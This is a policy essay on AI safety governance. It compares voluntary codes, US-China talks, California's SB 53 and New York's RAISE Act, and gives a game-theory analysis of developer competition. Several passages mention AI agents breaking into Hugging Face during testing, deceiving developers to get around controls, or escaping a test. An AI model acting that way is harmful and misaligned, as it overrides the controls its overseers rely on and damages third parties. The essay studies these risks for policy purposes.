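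In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the more practical proposals at the UN. He suggested to the Security Council that states begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. This order makes sense because a narrow ban is easier to define than "catastrophic outcomes". Verifying such a ban would still require inspectors and methods that the UN does not have.

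### The institutes that test models

Several governments already have institutes whose specialists test frontier models. These institutes formed an international network in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

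The network compares testing methods and runs joint exercises, but it cannot require companies to provide their models. Access depends on agreements between individual institutes and companies. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These five developers let government staff evaluate models before release, which is closer to verification than anything the Hiroshima or Seoul texts require. But a company that disliked the results could decline to renew its agreement.

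The same American agreements partly make up for gaps in the codes' membership. Google, xAI and the United States government did not sign the Paris Call, but an American institute can test both companies' models. The public learns less from these tests than it would from a published evaluation, because the institute and the company can keep the findings private.

### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

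China has created its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it as an independent organization headquartered in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African states.

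The organisation's main appeal is access to AI. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own capability and avoid depending on a few American companies. Experts at a Brookings discussion a week later thought it was mostly for show and saw no clear commitments in it. They also described African participation as slight, although ten of the 29 founders are African. Pakistan gave a sense of the members' priorities when it told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". With those priorities, the organisation is unlikely to begin by setting thresholds at which developers must withhold a model.

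The talks between the United States and China involve only two governments, but those two matter most. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%. All other countries together, including the six states that signed the Paris Call, have 10%. Some American companies signed that declaration, but their government has no duty to act on it.

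The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

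The incident channel resembles the early warning system that the Paris Call's signatories said they wanted to explore. It would link the governments of the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based, which the Paris system cannot do. Neither statement defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The EU code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but an American official who learned that an American model was attacking a Chinese company's systems would have no comparable rule to follow.

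After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which operations count as major.

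The understanding addresses a catastrophic risk that all four codes leave out because they are for developers, not armed forces. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes this risk. But the understanding does not address the risk of an agent escaping from a company's test.

### California puts a number on catastrophe

California's state law SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, has the most precise definition of catastrophic risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The model in the earlier EU example used 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. With the same training data, it would need about 1.7 trillion parameters instead of 500 billion to reach California's threshold.

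California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Because serious injuries count, an attack that put 60 people in intensive care and killed nobody would be large enough. Summaries such as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* often give the threshold as more than 50 deaths.

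In addition to specifying the size of the harm, the definition requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so repeating a textbook would not count as help with a weapon.

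These conditions produce some odd results. The definition of "catastrophic risk" would easily cover a small group using a model's expert help to release a deadly pathogen. But on a literal reading, it would not cover a criminal gang directing a model through a power grid attack that caused $2 billion in damage, unless the model also escaped someone's control. People supervised the attack, and it involved no CBRN weapon. The EU code would treat this danger as cyber offence, which developers must always assess.

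Election manipulation falls outside the Californian definition too, even if it led to a civil war that killed thousands, because persuading voters is not one of the three listed acts. Harm that builds up gradually is also hard to fit into the definition. If an agent acting alone stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft might count as a separate incident.

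The number also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer knows it has to consider an accident that could kill 51 people, but not whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of that accident is "material". The companies' own safety frameworks have the same gap. Legislators did change the number, which was 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly analysed.

### What the state laws require

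California's SB 53 requires a developer with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The framework must cover the company's thresholds and safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. None of the voluntary codes requires regular reports on risk from internal use, although the attacks of 2026 came from models that were being tested.

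The duty to report incidents is narrower than the one in the EU code. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve physical harm or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

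The New York legislature's version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter overall than California's law, although its threshold for "critical harm" required more deaths. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave that threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, which copied much of California's text and kept several of New York's provisions.

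Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes the final version of the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the same thresholds for computation and revenue. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office that can write further rules, so the state can respond to a new danger without passing another law.

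The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is 0.006% of revenue, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine is 3%. The European Commission can also keep a model off the market, a power that neither state law gives officials. The state laws matter mainly because they make false statements and broken promises illegal, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to check that managers follow its safety framework.

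### Voluntary rules in the United States and China

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. Officials choose the models through a classified process, so outsiders can't compare its criteria with California's or the EU's.

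Thirty days is still more definite than anything in the Hiroshima and Seoul texts on outside testing, and a little longer than the 20 business days that the EU code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But it is a maximum, and Tanner and colleagues found that the order doesn't directly mention testing. The order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, with CAISI's parent agency advising. It is unclear whether CAISI's testers will use the access.

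In September the White House added a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. President Trump called it "morally binding".

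All six companies had also signed at Seoul, but the promise of an external auditor is new for most of them. That promise goes further than California's SB 53, which only requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Meta signed the accord even though it had rejected the EU code and stayed out of the Paris Call. The accord has no thresholds or promise to stop, and its terms are general enough for each company to interpret.

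In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary AI Safety Commitments under a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the risks of frontier AI. METR lists an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, of how these commitments mirror the ones made at Seoul.

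The resemblance is closest on testing and security. The Chinese commitments lack the central Seoul promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them. But they cover developers that the international codes do not. DeepSeek has signed none of the four codes and has published no safety framework, so the Chinese commitments are the closest thing to a safety promise that outsiders can hold it to.

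### How a company policy became a law

Much of the wording in these texts comes from earlier ones. The Hiroshima code's list of dangers comes from promises that American companies had made to the White House, and New York copied wording from California's law. The safety framework has spread furthest, starting as a single company's policy and becoming a legal duty in two American states.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed. Companies could then change or drop their frameworks at will. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged in the Seoul commitments to publish frameworks with thresholds and conditions for stopping. In July 2025, the EU code made having a framework the first of its ten safety commitments, added measurable risk tiers, and required companies to send their frameworks to a regulator.

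California's legislators took the idea from what developers were already doing. They wrote in the law's findings that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They therefore made publication compulsory. New York then adopted the same language.

The framework gained legal force on the way but lost some of its content:

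| Stage | Thresholds | Promise to stop if the risk is intolerable | Publication | Consequence of ignoring the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023 | Company's choice | Company's choice | Company's choice | Embarrassment |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Required | Required | Required | Embarrassment |
| EU code, 2025 | Required, with measurable tiers | Required | Summaries, where necessary | Fines, if the company has also breached the AI Act |
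| California, 2025 | Required | Not required | Required, with some redactions | Civil penalties |
| New York, from 2027 | Required | Not required | Required, with some redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, then releases a model without the test. Under the Seoul commitments, critics can complain. Under the EU code, the AI Office can ask for an explanation and investigate whether the company has breached the AI Act. In California, skipping the test is itself a violation, because a large developer must comply with the framework it has published.

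The company could avoid that by changing the framework first. California requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. A developer could therefore remove its promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with the law if it published the change and its justification on time. This is harder under the Seoul text, which commits companies to stop regardless of what is in their own frameworks. The voluntary pledge is stricter than the statute on this point, although nobody can enforce the pledge.

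California's law has also done more to make existing promises enforceable than to produce new ones, because few of the companies it covers lacked a framework already. Brookings estimates that about five to eight developers are large enough to qualify, and the five it names (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all published frameworks before SB 53 passed. The Seoul signatories that never published a framework, such as Mistral AI, are mostly smaller or based abroad.

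Legislators can only copy a practice that exists, so the first developers to adopt one have considerable influence over later rules. If the early frameworks had included a numerical limit on acceptable risk, the Seoul negotiators and the Californian legislature would have had a model for one. None did, and so each later text left the company to set that figure.

International practice can now also affect what domestic law requires of developers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A common testing method that grew out of the Paris Call could therefore enter a Californian company's framework without any change in the law, and the company would then be legally required to follow that framework. California must also review its definitions every year in light of international standards,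 starting by 1 January 2027.

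## Can a voluntary code restrain developers who compete?

The strongest argument against voluntary codes is that a company that slows down to be careful loses business to its competitors, while everyone shares the extra safety. This applies even to companies whose managers sincerely want the code to work.

### Why a company might break a promise it supports

Suppose a developer delays a model for three months to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. If the delay prevents a pandemic, the whole world benefits, including the developer's rivals, but only that developer loses sales. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each company does best when the others are careful and it is not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies will therefore invest less in safety than would be best for society, even if they all recognise the benefits.

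An example with two companies shows how this can defeat a code. The numbers are invented. They are each company's expected profit in billions of dollars and exclude harm to the public.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| A breaks the promise | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 10 by keeping its own and 12 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 7 by breaking it. A gets more by breaking its promise in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both companies therefore break their promises and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its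 own.

Developers describe their own position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July acknowledging that no company could realistically slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Experts told her that companies want neutral verification that their rivals are slowing down too.

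In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic cites a "collective action problem" to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what others do. If one developer paused and the rest continued, the company argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, agree that the problem is real but conclude that if only collective action can work, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

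### How large must a penalty be?

In the example, the most a company can gain by breaking its promise is 2 (12 instead of 10), so an expected penalty above 2 makes keeping the promise the better choice whatever the other company does. Suppose the penalty is 3. If B keeps its promise, A gets 10 by keeping its own and 9 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 4 by breaking it. Both companies would therefore keep their promises and get 10 each, which is more than they would get without the penalty, and neither would have to pay it.

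The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 4:

0.5 × fine > 2, so fine > 4

If the regulator catches only one breach in ten, the fine must exceed 20 to deter a breach, which is more than the lone defector earns. Inspections and whistleblowers therefore matter as much as the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The Hiroshima, Seoul and Paris texts include no fines, and outsiders cannot see many possible breaches.

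Damage to a company's reputation can also serve as a penalty. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's earlier promise to pause made it riskier for the company to release a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. But a strict promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, which is a serious weakness when the company does most of the testing itself.

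### Repeated dealings

Real developers face the choice again with each generation of models, and a company that breaks its promise today may find that its rivals break theirs tomorrow. Suppose A and B each keep their promises until the other breaks one, and then never keep them again. A company that breaks its promise gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round, when it gets 7 instead of 10. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the company values each round at 40% or more of the one before:

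3 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 2

If the other company takes two rounds to notice the breach, the required figure rises to about 63%. Secrecy therefore makes cooperation harder even between companies that expect to compete for years.

Experiments suggest that a company's position in the race matters too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development earns a player more in every round, whatever the rival does, but adds to a risk that the player faces later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If company boards behave like these volunteers, which is uncertain, a code is most likely to fail with developers that are trying to catch up.

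### When a disaster would hurt both companies

Catastrophic risk differs from most business risks because one company's accident could ruin its rivals as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes more likely the further the leading company gets ahead of safety research.

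When the danger is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When the danger is high enough, restraint can still last but an unconditional race cannot, because the leading company would gain by slowing down for a while.

The two-company example can also show the intermediate case. Suppose that if either company breaks its promise, there is a one-in-four chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits. If B keeps its promise, A does better to keep its own and get 10, because breaking it would yield an expected 9 (three quarters of 12). But if B breaks its promise, A faces the danger anyway, and can expect 5.25 by breaking its own promise and 4.5 by keeping it. A code could help here without any penalty, by giving each company good reason to expect the other to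 keep its promise.

This works only if the chance of disaster is above one in six. At one in twenty, which most people would find appalling, a company that broke the promise alone would still get 11.4. The companies in the example count only their own losses, so a danger that is far too high for the public can still fail to change their behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption about profits, and note that restraint would be easier if companies took losses to society into account.

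They also find that, at intermediate levels of danger, restraint may break down if companies can hide their internal models for too long before release. This supports codes that require disclosure about unreleased models, even if those codes do nothing else.

### Liability, customers and staff

Liability discourages carelessness in the way a fine does, because a company expects to pay for the harm it causes. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the worst accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses making the whole industry liable for losses that remain after a catastrophe. It also argues that compulsory insurance could raise developers' profits by helping them avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident that turns the public against all of them.

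Customers can also reward caution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the benefits of reliable systems as one reason competition does not always reduce safety. A bank may well pay more for a model that rarely makes mistakes, but it has little reason to check whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

Employees have more information and sometimes more leverage, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly after a frightening event. One would not expect this from the simple example.

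### The best case for voluntary codes

Supporters of voluntary codes can argue that a code can take effect sooner than a treaty because it does not need ratification. The Council of Europe's treaty, for example, still needs ratifications.

Flexibility matters because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A law that had fixed a biological threshold in 2023 might have been very hard to apply. A voluntary code lets companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues point out, and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk.

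Under a code, a company can also make one promise that covers its work in every country. A code can give developers common terms for describing their thresholds, which makes it easier for critics to spot a weak one. Publishing a promise puts a company's reputation at stake and can change its internal priorities. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Tech Monitor quotes Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that the Seoul frameworks would help countries balance innovation and safety.

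Lawmakers can draw on voluntary codes when they write laws, as they did with safety frameworks in California and New York. This may be the codes' most important benefit, because a law can add the penalties that the codes lack.

The two-company example captures only some of these benefits. Damage to a company's reputation counts as a penalty, and a common language raises the chance of being caught. Reach across borders determines whether both companies have made the promise. The example leaves out speed and flexibility because it assumes that the companies already know what keeping the promise means. It also treats the rules as fixed, so it cannot show the value of a weak code that leads to a stronger law.

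### Companies and governments that stay out

If B never signs the code and carries on as before, A gets 6 by following it and 7 by ignoring it. A code that the least cautious developers refuse may therefore burden only those that sign it, and customers may move to the companies that take more risks.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios. A Chinese official could say the same about the United States, and each side would then confirm the other's expectations.

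The most obvious limit on the Paris Call is the absence of the United States and China, and BetaKit questions how effective the declaration can be without them. The EU's absence also matters, because the EU is the only party to any of the four codes that can enforce one. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa, notes that the Élysée's list of participants in the Paris meeting included no official EU representatives.

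A group that doesn't include every developer can still be useful if its members are ahead. Under its policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match competitors' protections if every competitor with a comparable model can show that its own risks are contained. But neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a binding promise would matter most. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

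Refusing to sign does not always mean a developer is careless. Google did not sign the Paris Call but has published a safety framework, whereas Mistral AI signed it and had not published a framework by June 2026.

A milder code attracts more signatures but may not change what developers do. American, Chinese and Emirati companies could all join at Seoul partly because each would set its own thresholds. In the example, a code that allowed everything the companies already planned to do would leave both with 7, even if both followed it. Wang and colleagues warn that such a promise can give the illusion of significant action. The EU partly avoids this problem because its law also binds companies that refuse the code, such as Meta, but only if they offer their models in Europe.

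Rivals might try to agree on stricter terms among themselves, but a joint decision to delay products can look like collusion. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and explores how American policy could allow it.

### Adding enforcement

In a 2024 statement that Tech Monitor quoted, Yoshua Bengio called the Seoul commitments an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Florian Martin-Bariteau was harsher about the Paris Call, which he expected to fail without regulators to follow it up. He also told Global News that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, "doesn't seem to like actual regulators".

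Carney's government has used voluntary agreements elsewhere, including one with AI companies on noise, water and electricity use at data centres. It has also announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which signed the Paris Call, so Canada would have a financial interest in a company it might later need to restrain.

The American government defends the voluntary approach as a way to keep its lead over China. Some critics of regulation worry instead that government intervention would mainly protect the largest companies from competition, because small developers would find expensive tests harder to afford. Rules can exempt small developers, though, as California's revenue threshold does for most duties.

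At the G7 lunch in Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that governments should accept the offer, provided that they and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. Otherwise, he wrote, the result would be "only a suggestion, not a standard".

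One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted, which makes international finance harder for them. This precedent is useful because it backs standards with a real penalty without needing a new treaty. For AI, the equivalent might be to deny careless developers access to major markets or computing power. But Wheeler's own proposals mostly concern competition and access to AI infrastructure, so someone would still have to write the standards for catastrophic risk. The United States, which Hassabis wanted to lead the work, also declined to join a common G7 text on AI safety four months later.

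Companies' support for shared rules may also weaken when legislators propose specific ones. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". But Axios reports that New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Audits would do more than these safeguards to solve the problem in the two-company example, because they would let each company check that its rival was keeping the same promise.
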